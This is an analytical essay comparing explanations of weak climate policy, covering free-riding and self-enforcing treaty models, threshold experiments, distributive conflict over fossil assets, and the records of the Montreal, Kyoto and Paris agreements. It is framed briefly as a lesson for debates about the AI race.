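# Commons tragedy or capitalism: what the climate debate over causes can teach the debate over the AI race

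## What are the rival explanations of failure on climate change?

People cause climate change by burning coal, oil and natural gas, which releases carbon dioxide. This gas traps heat and stays in the atmosphere for a very long time. Its concentration rose from about 280 parts per million in 1750 to more than 400 by 2018. Governments have acknowledged the danger in treaties since the early 1990s, but global emissions kept rising for most of the next three decades.

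Governments promised in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) to stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level, but set no binding cuts. High-income countries agreed in the Kyoto Protocol (1997) to hold their emissions about 5 percent below the 1990 level over 2008–2012, though the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement (2015) lets every country choose its own target and sets no penalty for missing it.

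People who agree about the physics disagree about why efforts to limit climate change have achieved so little, and they favor different remedies as a result. Someone who thinks countries are waiting for one another to act will want a treaty with penalties. Someone who thinks coal and oil interests are winning the domestic political fight will want to strengthen their opponents. Someone who thinks production for profit is the cause will expect little from either. Others doubt that the world needs to wait for a single agreement.

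### The pasture and the atmosphere

Economists usually start from the *externality*, which Nordhaus (2018) defined in his Nobel lecture, *Climate change*, as an activity whose costs or benefits spill outside the market and so are not reflected in prices. A motorist, for example, pays for petrol but not for the warming it causes. Many externalities, such as a factory muddying a stream, stay within one country, where a government can tax or forbid them. But carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Texas does the same harm as a tonne from Bengal, and no government has authority over all the sources.

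The best-known example of this kind of problem is a pasture open to all, which the American ecologist Garrett Hardin described in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He took the example from William Forster Lloyd, who had lectured on it at Oxford in 1833. Each herdsman keeps the whole profit from an extra animal, while all the herds share the loss of grass. Suppose ten herdsmen use the pasture, and an extra cow brings its owner $100 but costs the ten herds together $200 in lost grazing. The owner's share of the loss is $20, so the cow is worth adding. If all ten add a cow for the same reason, each gains $100 and loses $200. Nobody has miscalculated, and nobody can fix the problem alone, because a man who removes his cow gives up $100 to save himself $20.

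Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which sounds harsher than his examples. A person who might like to rob a bank still supports laws against bank robbery, since he does not want everyone else robbing banks, and cities ration parking with meters. But Hardin was writing chiefly about population, and readers who cite him on climate use his pasture example and leave out most of the essay. Hardin (1998) recalled in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* that the essay began as an address to a scientific society on human overpopulation, and the freedom he most wanted to limit was the freedom to have children. He thought that parents enjoy the gains of a large family while everyone shares the burden.

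Critics have also objected that real commons seldom worked like Hardin's. *The Tragedy of Limitless Growth* (MacLellan, 2015) recounts John Frow's objection that English farming communities shared out scarce resources through intricate customary rights. Frow attributed the end of those commons to capitalist agriculture and political power, so the history of the commons has rival explanations too. In 1998 Hardin conceded that, judging by his critics, his "weightiest mistake" was to leave out the word "unmanaged". He wrote that a managed commons may work or fail, under socialism or private enterprise, and that only an unmanaged one is certain to end in ruin. His concession changes less for climate than it might seem to, because nobody managed the atmosphere for most of industrial history.

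Nordhaus was already applying the grazing image to carbon dioxide in *How Fast Should We Graze the Global Commons?* (1982). The word "commons" covers two things that economists separate. A *common-pool resource*, such as a fishery or a groundwater basin, is hard to fence off, and each user leaves less of it for the rest. A *public good*, such as national defence or a weather forecast, is also hard to fence off, but one person's use leaves no less for others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom counted the atmosphere among common-pool resources in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), and described averting climate change as a public good in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009). Both descriptions fit, because the air's room for carbon runs out as people fill it, while a stable climate benefits everybody, including those who contributed nothing towards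 it. Enjoying that benefit without contributing is called *free-riding*.

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, usually model the herdsmen's predicament as a *prisoner's dilemma*. Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a shorter sentence for informing on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve longer than if both had kept silent. The economist Mancur Olson generalized the idea in 1965. He argued that when the burden of contributing falls on the contributor but the benefits spread over everyone, people hold back, and those who were contributing may stop once they notice that others are holding back. A *collective action problem* is any situation in which each party does better by not contributing, though all would be better off if everyone contributed.

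The prisoner's dilemma is at best a rough guide to how governments act on climate change. Ostrom listed the conditions needed to derive its prediction of no cooperation at all: the players must know all the payoffs, choose at the same moment without talking, have nobody to enforce a promise, and play once or a limited number of times. Governments do lack an enforcer, but they talk about climate at length and face much the same choice year after year, with no last round in sight.

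### Four explanations

Free-riding between countries has long been economists' usual explanation. Nordhaus illustrated it with an example that reverses the herdsmen's case. A country could spend $100 on cutting emissions and spare the world $200 of damage, but perhaps only $20 of that benefit would fall inside its own borders, so it declines to spend the money. If ten such countries all paid, each would spend $100 and receive $200 in benefits. Each would still prefer to let the other nine pay and receive $180 for nothing. On this view, better domestic government would not solve the problem, because even a perfectly democratic country acting alone in its own interest would do very little. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, likewise argued in *International Cooperation* (2015) that climate change is a global commons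 problem because the gases mix globally, and that significant progress requires countries to cooperate.

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in 2020 that the main struggle over climate policy lies inside countries. Levine's *what if climate change isn’t a tragedy of the commons?* explains that some people gain from such policy, including solar panel makers, environmental engineers, and residents of cities that run on renewable power and compete with cities that depend on coal. Their gains are tangible and come soon. Other people lose, and the result is a *distributive conflict* between those who gain and those who lose from a policy. A subsidy then not only saves carbon but also enlarges the group that will vote and lobby for the next measure, which may be a harder one, like a tax. Kennard and Schnakenberg's *Comment* (2023) disputes Aklin and Mildenberger's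 case, which depends on the premise that free-riding would lead countries to match one another's efforts and to do nothing without a formal agreement to restrain free-riders.

Anti-capitalist writers blame capitalism itself. They argue that firms that must keep accumulating will overrun any limit the planet sets, and that agreements among states committed to the same growth will not stop them. Andreas Malm offers a historical version of the argument, in which profit came to depend on burning fossil fuel. MacLellan finds a version even in Hardin. He reads the 1968 essay as aimed at Adam Smith's theory of markets, with shared property almost incidental, and takes the cause of ruin to be a doctrine of limitless growth that states follow as faithfully as firms do. If so, carbon trading is far too small a remedy. This reading is half convincing. Hardin did recall starting with Smith as his model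 and ending up agreeing with Lloyd, but he also thought that private enterprise could manage a commons, and he believed that population growth was the underlying reason for every restriction he proposed.

Ostrom accepted that climate change is a collective action problem, potentially the largest that people have knowingly faced. But she rejected the inference that nobody will act until a higher authority compels them, because her research had found many groups of users who govern a commons themselves. So she thought cities, regions and countries need not wait for a world treaty to act. Paavola (2011), in *Climate Change*, similarly argued that global governance may not be the most effective way to deal with a global commons problem. An obvious doubt is whether Ostrom's findings apply to the atmosphere, which has billions of users, since the self-governing groups she studied were small or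 medium-sized.

### Blaming companies and blaming capitalism

Blaming the oil companies for the failure on climate change is a separate claim from blaming capitalism, though the second can sound like a stronger version of the first. Many people who blame the oil companies don't object to capitalism.

Nordhaus accused interest groups of confusing the debate with misleading analyses of climate science and economic costs, and he counted political contributions among the obstacles to policy. Yet he proposed a price on carbon, which leaves private firms free to pursue profit and changes what is profitable. The British Academy paper *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* includes a similar account, in which the costs of action fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy. The paper then treats the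 outcome as a global collective action problem, so a person can blame the companies for much of the failure and still think free-riding is the right description of the whole.

One way to distinguish the two accusations is to imagine the accused companies gone. Someone who blames the companies for what they hid and whom they paid thinks their executives could have chosen differently, and would expect honest competitors or a legislature free of their lobbying to do much better. An anti-capitalist would expect other firms to replace the accused companies and behave in much the same way, because they would face the same pressure from investors and rivals. On this view, executives who had chosen differently would have lost their jobs or their market, and someone else would have sold the oil.

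Blaming particular firms and blaming capitalism require different evidence. A memo proving that a firm's managers understood the danger and concealed it is strong evidence against that firm. It gives little support to the anti-capitalist explanation, because it doesn't show that capitalism forces firms to act this way. Supporting that broader claim requires comparing whole economies, for instance by asking whether socialist states polluted less, or whether a capitalist economy can keep growing while its emissions fall.

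The choice of explanation also affects coalitions. Someone who wants to sue or tax an oil company can count a profitable wind turbine maker as an ally. An anti-capitalist may welcome the turbines but will see the same need to expand in the company that makes them. Others can take a middle position, that capitalism makes such conduct likely but strict regulation can restrain it. Much of the everyday argument probably falls in this middle ground, among people who have not had to choose between the two explanations.

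The explanations are compatible up to a point. Countries can free-ride on one another while coal interests win at home, and Nordhaus himself named ignorance, lobbying and short-sightedness alongside free-riding. They conflict over which cause matters most. *International cooperation*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2022 report, notes that earlier IPCC reports treated climate cooperation primarily as a commons problem. The chapter sets several frameworks side by side and includes Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence. It also observes that the choice of framework affects what people accept as progress. Analysts who think in terms of a commons look at total emissions, find them still growing, and tend to judge the Paris Agreement harshly. Analysts who study how industries change look at the spread of wind power, solar power and electric vehicles, and are more hopeful about the same treaty.

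People who argue about the AI race (the pressure on AI developers and states to move faster because rivals might get ahead) turn to climate because the debate there is similar. Some blame a failure to coordinate among parties who would all prefer to go slower, and others blame the companies that profit from speed, or the profit motive itself. Climate politics offers more than thirty years of treaties, taxes and campaigns for testing such claims, a far longer record than AI politics has.

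## Does free-riding explain why countries do too little?

Nordhaus's example of free-riding can be turned into a game with small numbers. Each of ten equal countries can make one emissions cut, which costs it 4 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, itself included. A country that cuts alone loses 3. If all ten cut, each gains 6, but a country that doesn't cut while the other nine do gains 9.

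A country in this game is better off by 3 if it doesn't cut emissions, whatever the others do. Its best choice never changes, so it has no reason to punish a laggard or reward a leader. Much of the later dispute over the evidence depends on this point.

The assumption of equal size matters too. Suppose one large country received 5 of the 10 units of benefit from each cut. Each cut would cost it 4 units, so it would cut without a treaty. If free-riding is the main obstacle, countries that suffer a large share of the world's climate damage should therefore do the most on their own, and small countries should do almost nothing.

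### Why self-enforcing treaties stay small

A treaty is the obvious remedy, but nobody can enforce one, so it has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that no country can gain by staying out and no member can gain by breaking its promises. The economist Scott Barrett concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such treaties can do little to improve matters. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), he proved this result for a game of the same form as the one above.

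In his model, the members of a treaty choose what is best for them as a group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself. Suppose five of the ten countries join. Each cut costs 4 and brings the members 5 between them, so they all cut and each gains 1. If one leaves, the remaining four get only 4 between them from each cut, which is what it costs, so they have no reason to go on. If they stop, the country that left gains 0 instead of 1, so it would have done better to stay.

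A sixth member would make the treaty unstable. When six members cut emissions, each gains 2. If one leaves, the other five still gain from cutting, so they continue, and the country that left gains 5 without cutting. The treaty therefore settles at five members.

The six could threaten to stop altogether if anyone left. Game theorists had long known that threats like this can sustain cooperation in groups of any size, provided the players are patient and meet repeatedly. Barrett doubted that anyone would carry the threat out. If one country left a treaty of all ten, the other nine would each have to give up a gain of 5 to punish it, and they would do better to renegotiate and continue without it. He therefore counted only punishments that the punishers would not want to renegotiate.

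The size of the stable treaty depends on the benefit of a cut. In the table, the cost stays at 4 and only the benefit changes.

| Benefit of one cut to each country | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain if all ten cut | Total gain under the stable treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 260 | 52 |

All ten countries join when the treaty is worth almost nothing, because if one left, the rest would no longer gain by cutting emissions. When cuts are very valuable, two countries gain by making them on their own, so they can't credibly threaten to stop, and the other eight stay out. This illustrates Barrett's result that large stable coalitions form only where cooperation gains little. He said that three countries are too many to cooperate on some problems, while even 200 are few enough on others.

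Barrett also separated joining a treaty from obeying it. Scholars of international law disagreed about whether countries keep their promises out of habit and respect for law or from fear of sanctions. He assumed for the sake of argument that countries always keep them, and in the basic version of the model this did not increase cooperation. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left, so a treaty that can stop members from leaving can also stop them from cheating. The hard part is getting countries to join. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside it, and Barrett noted that Kyoto had no such restriction.

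In a recent survey, *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) reports an even gloomier result, that at most three countries join in a common version of the model. But the number depends heavily on the assumptions. Karp and Simon (2012) objected that economists had based their consensus on a few convenient examples, and they identified conditions under which a stable coalition can be large even when there is much to gain from cooperating.

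Harstad found that the length of a treaty can also weaken the incentive to free-ride. Countries that have already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press them to accept tougher limits at the next negotiation. Countries foresee this and invest less when a treaty is short. Members might sign a long treaty if many countries joined, but only a short one if some stayed out, in the hope of a larger membership later. Staying out would then lead to a short treaty and less investment, which makes it less attractive, so the coalition can grow.

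So the claim that climate treaties must be tiny is uncertain, although in most versions of the models it is still hard to get countries to join. The models are hard to test because, as Harstad observes, the world has had essentially two global climate agreements. His model, like Barrett's, also treats each country as a single decision-maker. Such a model can explain why governments that want lower emissions fail to agree, but it assumes that they want lower emissions.

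### What people do when they share a catastrophe

In the ten-country game, every emissions cut brings the same benefit. But climate change might have a threshold beyond which an ice sheet collapses or a forest dies back. Experimenters have tested how people act in this situation when playing for real money.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues, in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), sorted students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90 percent chance of losing it in ten of the groups, 50 percent in another ten, and 10 percent in the last ten.

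A student who paid a fair share, €20, could keep €20 if the group reached its target. A student who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 on average when the risk of losing everything was 90 percent, €20 when it was 50 percent and €36 when it was 10 percent. The results partly followed these incentives. At 10 percent, where refusing to pay made good sense, no group reached the target, and at 50 percent one in ten did. At 90 percent, five groups of ten reached it, but the other five failed even though their members could expect to lose nearly all the money they kept.

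Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg asked whether it matters that nobody knows where the threshold is. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), they gave each member of a ten-person group ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1. Each chip contributed paid every member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before contributing, the players could propose a target and announce nonbinding pledges.

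When players knew the threshold was 150 chips, about eight in ten groups reached it. Groups that knew only that it lay between 100 and 200 typically contributed fewer than 100, which made the loss certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

The incentives explain the contrast. If the threshold is known to be 150 and each player is due to give 15 chips, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves less than €1 and loses €15, so nobody who trusts the others wants to hold back. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the player who gives the chip, and the chip earns that player another 5 cents, but it costs €1. It is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they should all want it given, but each would prefer somebody else to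 give it.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then tested narrower ranges of uncertainty. Theory suggested that collective action would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it, and behaviour did differ sharply on either side of that line. According to the review of such experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people still contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

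Climate scientists cannot name the exact temperature at which an ice sheet becomes unstable, so governments probably face the kind of uncertainty under which cooperation failed in the experiments. This supports the free-riding explanation. But the players in the experiments all started with the same money and all stood to lose from the catastrophe. None of them owned a coal mine or had to win an election against someone who did. The experiments show that free-riding can stop people from cooperating even when they want the same thing, but they don't show whether governments fail for that reason.

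### Aklin and Mildenberger's test

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Aklin and Mildenberger looked for free-riding in the political record by testing two predictions. The first was that governments would practise *conditional cooperation*, acting only if others acted and stopping when others stopped. The second was that governments would do very little without a formal agreement.

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, when the United States was the world's largest emitter. If other governments had been acting on condition that the Americans did too, they should have slowed down. Aklin and Mildenberger compared the adoption of climate policies before and after the withdrawal and found no slowdown. Most of the other governments ratified the treaty anyway, and many passed laws that it did not require.

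Surveys of the public mostly support this. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), found little enthusiasm in the United States and 25 other countries for restraining fossil fuel use if and only if other countries do the same. They found much more support for imposing economic sanctions on polluters and shaming them. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten large emitters to test whether one government's pledge makes people elsewhere want more ambitious policy. Unconditional pledges had this effect, but promises to act if others act did not, even though such promises should appeal to conditional cooperators.

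In survey research from 2013, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve found that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States prefer climate agreements that more countries join. This is compatible with evidence that support for climate action doesn't depend on what other countries do. People can want other countries to join without making that a condition of their own support, much as most people would prefer that their neighbours recycled but recycle regardless.

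The awkward cases for Aklin and Mildenberger are those in which politicians gave free-riding as their reason for not acting. The best known is the Byrd–Hagel resolution of July 1997, passed a few months before the Kyoto conference. The US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the country should not sign a treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that set new limits for rich countries without also committing developing countries in the same period. This looks like a clear statement of conditional cooperation, combined with a dispute over whether rich countries should go first.

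Aklin and Mildenberger read the Byrd-Hagel resolution as domestic politics. Robert Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state, and on their account the opponents of climate policy used the exemption for developing countries as an argument against a treaty they would have opposed anyway. Senators also agreed less than the unanimous vote suggests, since some who wanted a treaty, such as John Kerry, voted for the resolution too.

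They read Bush's reversal in the same way. In a March 2001 letter to senators, he said he opposed Kyoto because it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would hurt the economy. He also abandoned a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from American power plants, citing energy prices. That promise had never depended on China or India, so complaints from coal producers and electricity companies explain why he broke it better than those countries' conduct does.

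Australia comes closer to a controlled comparison. John Howard's government refused to ratify Kyoto on the grounds that the United States was staying out and large developing countries had no binding limits. Kevin Rudd won the election of November 2007 and began ratification on his first day in office. Australia's government had changed, but the United States was still outside the protocol, and China and India still had no binding limits.

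These readings are plausible, but they don't show that free-riding was unimportant. An argument about China helps a coal-state senator oppose the treaty only if some voters care whether other countries contribute. Perhaps free-riding mattered less as a motive of governments than as a grievance that a minority with a stake in the outcome could stir up.

### Does free-riding imply that countries copy one another?

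Kennard and Schnakenberg raised the more damaging objection that standard models of free-riding imply neither prediction, and that the evidence from 2001 therefore has no bearing on whether free-riding explains climate politics.

The ten-country game supports their point about matching. Each country there refuses to cut whatever the others do, so an American withdrawal would change nobody's behaviour. In other versions of the game, the withdrawal would make others do more. Suppose a cut still costs 4, but the first cut brings each country 5 and the second brings each only 3. One country will cut without any treaty, because it gains 1. The other nine will free-ride, because a country making the second cut would lose 1, even though that cut would bring the ten countries 30 in total. If the country that cut stops, another has a reason to take its place.

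Economists call efforts of this kind *strategic substitutes*, because when one country does more, others do less. Many models of climate policy assume that countries respond this way. Under such a model, continued lawmaking after 2001 is unsurprising.

The idea that countries match each other's behavior comes from theories of how they might overcome free-riding, by cooperating when others cooperate and withdrawing when others withdraw. If matching had been holding Kyoto together, the American exit should have damaged it. Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence counts against that claim about matching, which many diplomats believed and which influenced how they wrote treaties. It counts much less against the simpler claim that countries do too little because most of the benefit of cutting emissions goes abroad.

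In their reply, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), Aklin and Mildenberger still argued that the evidence for free-riding is missing. They have a point about the burden of proof, because if the theory is compatible with countries copying, ignoring and compensating for one another, its defenders ought to name an observation that would count against it. Kennard and Schnakenberg showed that one test fails to refute the theory, not that the theory is right.

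In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (2025), the political scientist Justin Melnick has since tested the assumption that countries treat each other's climate efforts as substitutes for their own. Using the climate laws of 199 countries and the European Union from 1990 to 2024, he found that a country passes more laws, not fewer, after a year in which others passed many. He found the same pattern with two indexes of policy strictness. On one of them, which covers 40 countries and runs from 0 to 6, a one-point rise in other countries' average strictness was associated with a rise of about 0.9 points in a country's own score the year after, even after he allowed for each country's long-run trend.

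Melnick then looked at two American elections. If efforts are substitutes, other countries should have passed more climate laws after Donald Trump won in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden won in 2020. After Trump's victory, he found a small drop that he could not distinguish from zero. After Biden's, he found a clear increase of about 7 percentage points in the chance that a country adopted a climate law in a given month, compared with an average of roughly 12 percent.

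Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from one another. In his model, two countries choose how much effort to make, one after the other. Neither knows how well a green economy will pay, but each has some private information about it. A country's payoff is *θ·g(A) − c(a)*, where *θ* is the unknown return, *A* is the countries' combined effort, *g* is a benefit that rises more and more slowly as combined effort grows, and *c(a)* is the cost of the country's own effort *a*. A large effort by the first country leaves less to gain from further effort, which tempts the second to free-ride. But the second also infers that the first had good news about *θ*, and becomes more willing to invest. Learning has the larger effect when the second country's optimism outweighs the risk of spending on policies whose return is uncertain.

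The country that moves first may want to leave the effort to the other. But doing nothing would suggest that it expects a poor return on that effort, which could discourage the other country from acting.

Melnick rightly urges some caution about the correlations. The number of laws passed by "everyone else" in a given year is nearly the same for every country, so anything that affected all of them at once, such as a fall in the price of solar panels, could produce the same pattern without any government responding to another. The estimate for 2020 uses about four years of data on each side of the election, a period that includes the pandemic, though he reports that the estimate holds up under several checks for such influences.

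Even taken at face value, the results don't rule out part of the free-riding explanation. Melnick distinguishes the claim that countries' efforts are substitutes from the claim that countries do too little because they ignore the harm they cause abroad. His data concern the first claim. The second could still be true, because countries could copy one another's laws and all still do much less than would be best for the world. A count of laws also doesn't measure how much each law costs.

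### Asset revaluation

Critics of the free-riding explanation still have to explain why climate policy is so weak. One possible explanation is distributive conflict, which Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale make specific by asking what happens to the things people own.

Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, divide assets into two kinds. *Climate-forcing assets*, such as oil fields, cattle farms and car plants, add to warming, and climate policy threatens their value. *Climate-vulnerable assets*, such as coastal property, fisheries and farms in dry areas, lose value if warming continues. Labour counts as an asset too, so a coal miner's skills are climate-forcing, like the mine. *Asset revaluation* is the rise or fall in the value of these assets because of climate change or climate policy.

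"Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change" calls climate politics "existential" because an asset's owner may lose everything. A tariff or a wage cut leaves people worse off, but a policy that ends coal burning makes a coal mine worthless. Selling the mine does little to reduce opposition to the policy, because the buyer has the same reason to fight it.

They compare this with the end of slavery, when a change in law took from slave-owners what they counted as property. The British Parliament compensated slave-owners, while in the United States bargaining failed and civil war followed. They offer this only as an analogy, but it explains their interest in compensation. A fossil fuel company that would never stop fighting a ban might accept a payment.

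The theory also describes how political power shifts over time. Wealth buys political influence, so when a climate-forcing asset loses value, its owners become less able to resist the next policy. Subsidies add to that policy's supporters. A government that acts alone may therefore make later policies easier to pass, in addition to cutting emissions. The ten-country game can't represent this effect because its countries have the same preferences in every round.

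Green set out the policy consequences in her book *Existential Politics* (2025). As Champatsingh (2025) summarises it, she argues that governments have misdiagnosed the political problem and spent three decades "managing tons" by measuring, reporting and trading emissions. She thinks net-zero targets, carbon prices and offsets all cater to the owners of fossil assets, who stand to lose trillions. The owners of green assets are fewer and weaker. She would use international tax, finance and trade rules to build up green owners and constrain fossil ones.

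The theory is less able to explain why owners of vulnerable assets have fought so much less hard than owners of oil fields, if both stand to lose as much. Free-riding is a plausible reason. A carbon tax directly hurts a national coal company but does almost nothing to protect a house in Miami, because the sea level there depends on the whole world's emissions. Even a homeowner with a lot to lose therefore gains very little from any one country's policy. Wind farm owners don't have this problem, because they receive their subsidies whatever other countries do. This may be why climate coalitions seem to rely more on people who profit from clean energy than on people threatened by warming.

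### Observations that separate the explanations

Inadequate climate policy fits both explanations, and so do the exemptions that governments give to steel and cement makers. A government may grant them because foreign competitors pay no carbon price or because the steel industry has good lobbyists, and usually both are true.

The European Union's pledge before the 2009 Copenhagen summit is another ambiguous case. The EU promised to cut emissions by 20 percent from their 1990 level by 2020 whatever others did, and offered to cut them by 30 percent if other rich countries made comparable commitments. It kept the target at 20 percent. Critics of the free-riding explanation can cite the cut that the EU promised unconditionally. Supporters can cite its decision not to go further, but Poland and much of European industry opposed the higher target, so that decision is not clear evidence of free-riding.

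Free-riding does not explain why some countries obstruct climate action. A free-rider wants other countries to cut emissions, since it hopes to enjoy the result. Colgan and colleagues point out that Saudi Arabia worked to undermine the IPCC's report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, which makes no sense for a free-rider. It makes sense for an oil exporter, because its oil loses value when *anyone* cuts emissions. The same test applies to companies within a country. A company that only wanted to avoid its share of the cost would be happy to see its rivals regulated, so one that opposes climate policy everywhere is defending an asset.

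Free-riding cannot explain why a government passes up a policy whose benefits at home outweigh its costs. Burning less coal, for example, reduces deaths from dirty air, and most of the lives saved are in the country that burns less. Ian Parry, Chandara Veung and Dirk Heine, in *How Much Carbon Pricing Is in Countries' Own Interests?* (2014), estimated that local gains of this kind would have justified an average carbon price of about $57 a tonne in the twenty largest emitters in 2010, before counting any benefit to the climate. Very few of those countries charged anything close to that. Opposition from those who would bear the cost can explain this, and perhaps neglect can too.

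The behaviour of small countries is also evidence against the free-riding explanation. Finland taxed carbon in 1990 and Sweden in 1991, before the first climate treaty existed, though neither could expect its tax to affect its own weather. Under the free-riding model, a small country has almost no reason to go first. The model's defenders can answer that a fuel tax raises money and reduces oil imports, but then domestic motives explain the taxes.

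This evidence suggests that distributive conflict explains much of the delay so far, since governments have failed to take many steps that would have been in their countries' own interest. But free-riding could become more important. As clean power gets cheaper, more cuts pay for themselves at home, leaving those that cost a country money and mainly benefit others. Removing carbon dioxide from the air and burying it is the clearest example, because it produces almost nothing to sell, doesn't clean the local air, and spreads its climate benefit over the whole world. Even a government that had overcome its coal lobby could prefer that another country pay for it.

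## What did treaties and carbon prices achieve?

If countries do too little about climate change because they leave the effort to others, governments should penalize countries that stay out of a treaty and charge for carbon at a rate that reflects the harm done abroad. Governments have tried both. Their best result came before any climate treaty, in protecting the ozone layer, which shields living things from the sun's ultraviolet light.

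### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone wherever people release them. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out CFCs and related chemicals. Every member of the United Nations later joined, and production of CFCs has almost ended. In 2022 a UN scientific panel expected the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

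Members of the Montreal Protocol could not trade ozone-depleting chemicals with outsiders. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, this ban removed the competitive advantage of staying outside. In 1990 the richer members set up a fund to pay for poorer countries' switch to substitutes, and China and India, which had stayed out, then joined. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* points out that both rich and poor members accepted binding commitments with dates. Rich countries had to give up halons, which are used to put out fires, by 1994 and developing countries by 2010, according to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*.

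The treaty had an easier task than a climate treaty does. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that phasing out CFCs would be worth far more to Americans than it cost, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country took part. The United States was therefore like the large country that cuts emissions without a treaty in the ten-country game.

A handful of companies also made most of the CFCs. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes the chemical firms DuPont and ICI as important influences on governments' negotiating positions. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only a small part of its revenue, and it expected to sell the substitutes. A ban would destroy some of DuPont's assets but raise the value of others, whereas a coal company has no such substitute to sell.

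Commercial interests affected the details too. An American diplomat recalls in an ADST oral history that the Europeans wanted to limit only production. They exported about 40 percent of what they produced, so they could have met the limit by exporting less while still supplying their own customers.

The Montreal Protocol fits both explanations of climate failure. Its trade ban and fund dealt with free-riding, while the substitutes eased the distributive conflict. Nobody can rerun the negotiations to see whether either would have been enough alone.

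### Kyoto

Kyoto, which had no trade ban, soon shrank. The United States stayed out, Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, 2013–2020. The countries that accepted targets for that period produced only about 15 percent of the world's emissions. The amendment creating the second period took effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

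The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol for its first period met their targets, though some had to buy credits from abroad. This is weak evidence of the treaty's effect, because some targets required no emissions cuts. Russia and Ukraine, for example, had limits far above their actual emissions after their industries collapsed in the 1990s.

To measure the Kyoto Protocol's effect, researchers have to estimate what its members would have emitted without it. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), found that Kyoto commitments cut emissions inside member countries by about 7 percent. But those countries then imported more goods whose production emitted carbon elsewhere, and the emissions caused by their consumption did not fall. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) compared large members with weighted combinations of similar countries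 that had no targets, and found little evidence of any cut. At best, then, Kyoto modestly reduced members' domestic emissions, and higher emissions abroad offset some or all of that reduction.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, argued that the Kyoto Protocol was "doomed from the start". When he simulated a coalition of its original members with no penalties for leaving, it collapsed every time. He also blamed the separate national targets. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then tempt one of them away with a better offer. Bargaining over how to divide permits has the same problem, which is one reason he prefers a single carbon price for all countries.

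Like Barrett's model, however, this one leaves out parties and lobbies, so it can't show that free-riding is what destroyed Kyoto.

### Paris and the Antalya conference

Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own non-binding pledge and must submit a new one every five years, which is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. It must also report its emissions and progress, and outside experts review the reports. A committee can advise a country that falls behind but can't punish it. Supporters hoped that publicity and pressure from other countries would raise the pledges over time.

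An American president can join or leave the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote. Donald Trump announced a withdrawal in 2017, which took effect in November 2020. No other country followed, and Joe Biden rejoined three months later. Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and in the same month he ordered the country to leave the 1992 framework convention as well. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated in *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) that the second withdrawal from Paris would cancel about 0.1°C of progress in lowering projected warming.

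According to UNEP's 2026 report, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), countries' current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035 if they were all kept. Even a path that overshoots 1.5°C of warming and returns to it by 2100 would require a cut of 45 percent. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that warming would reach 2.6°C this century if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies.

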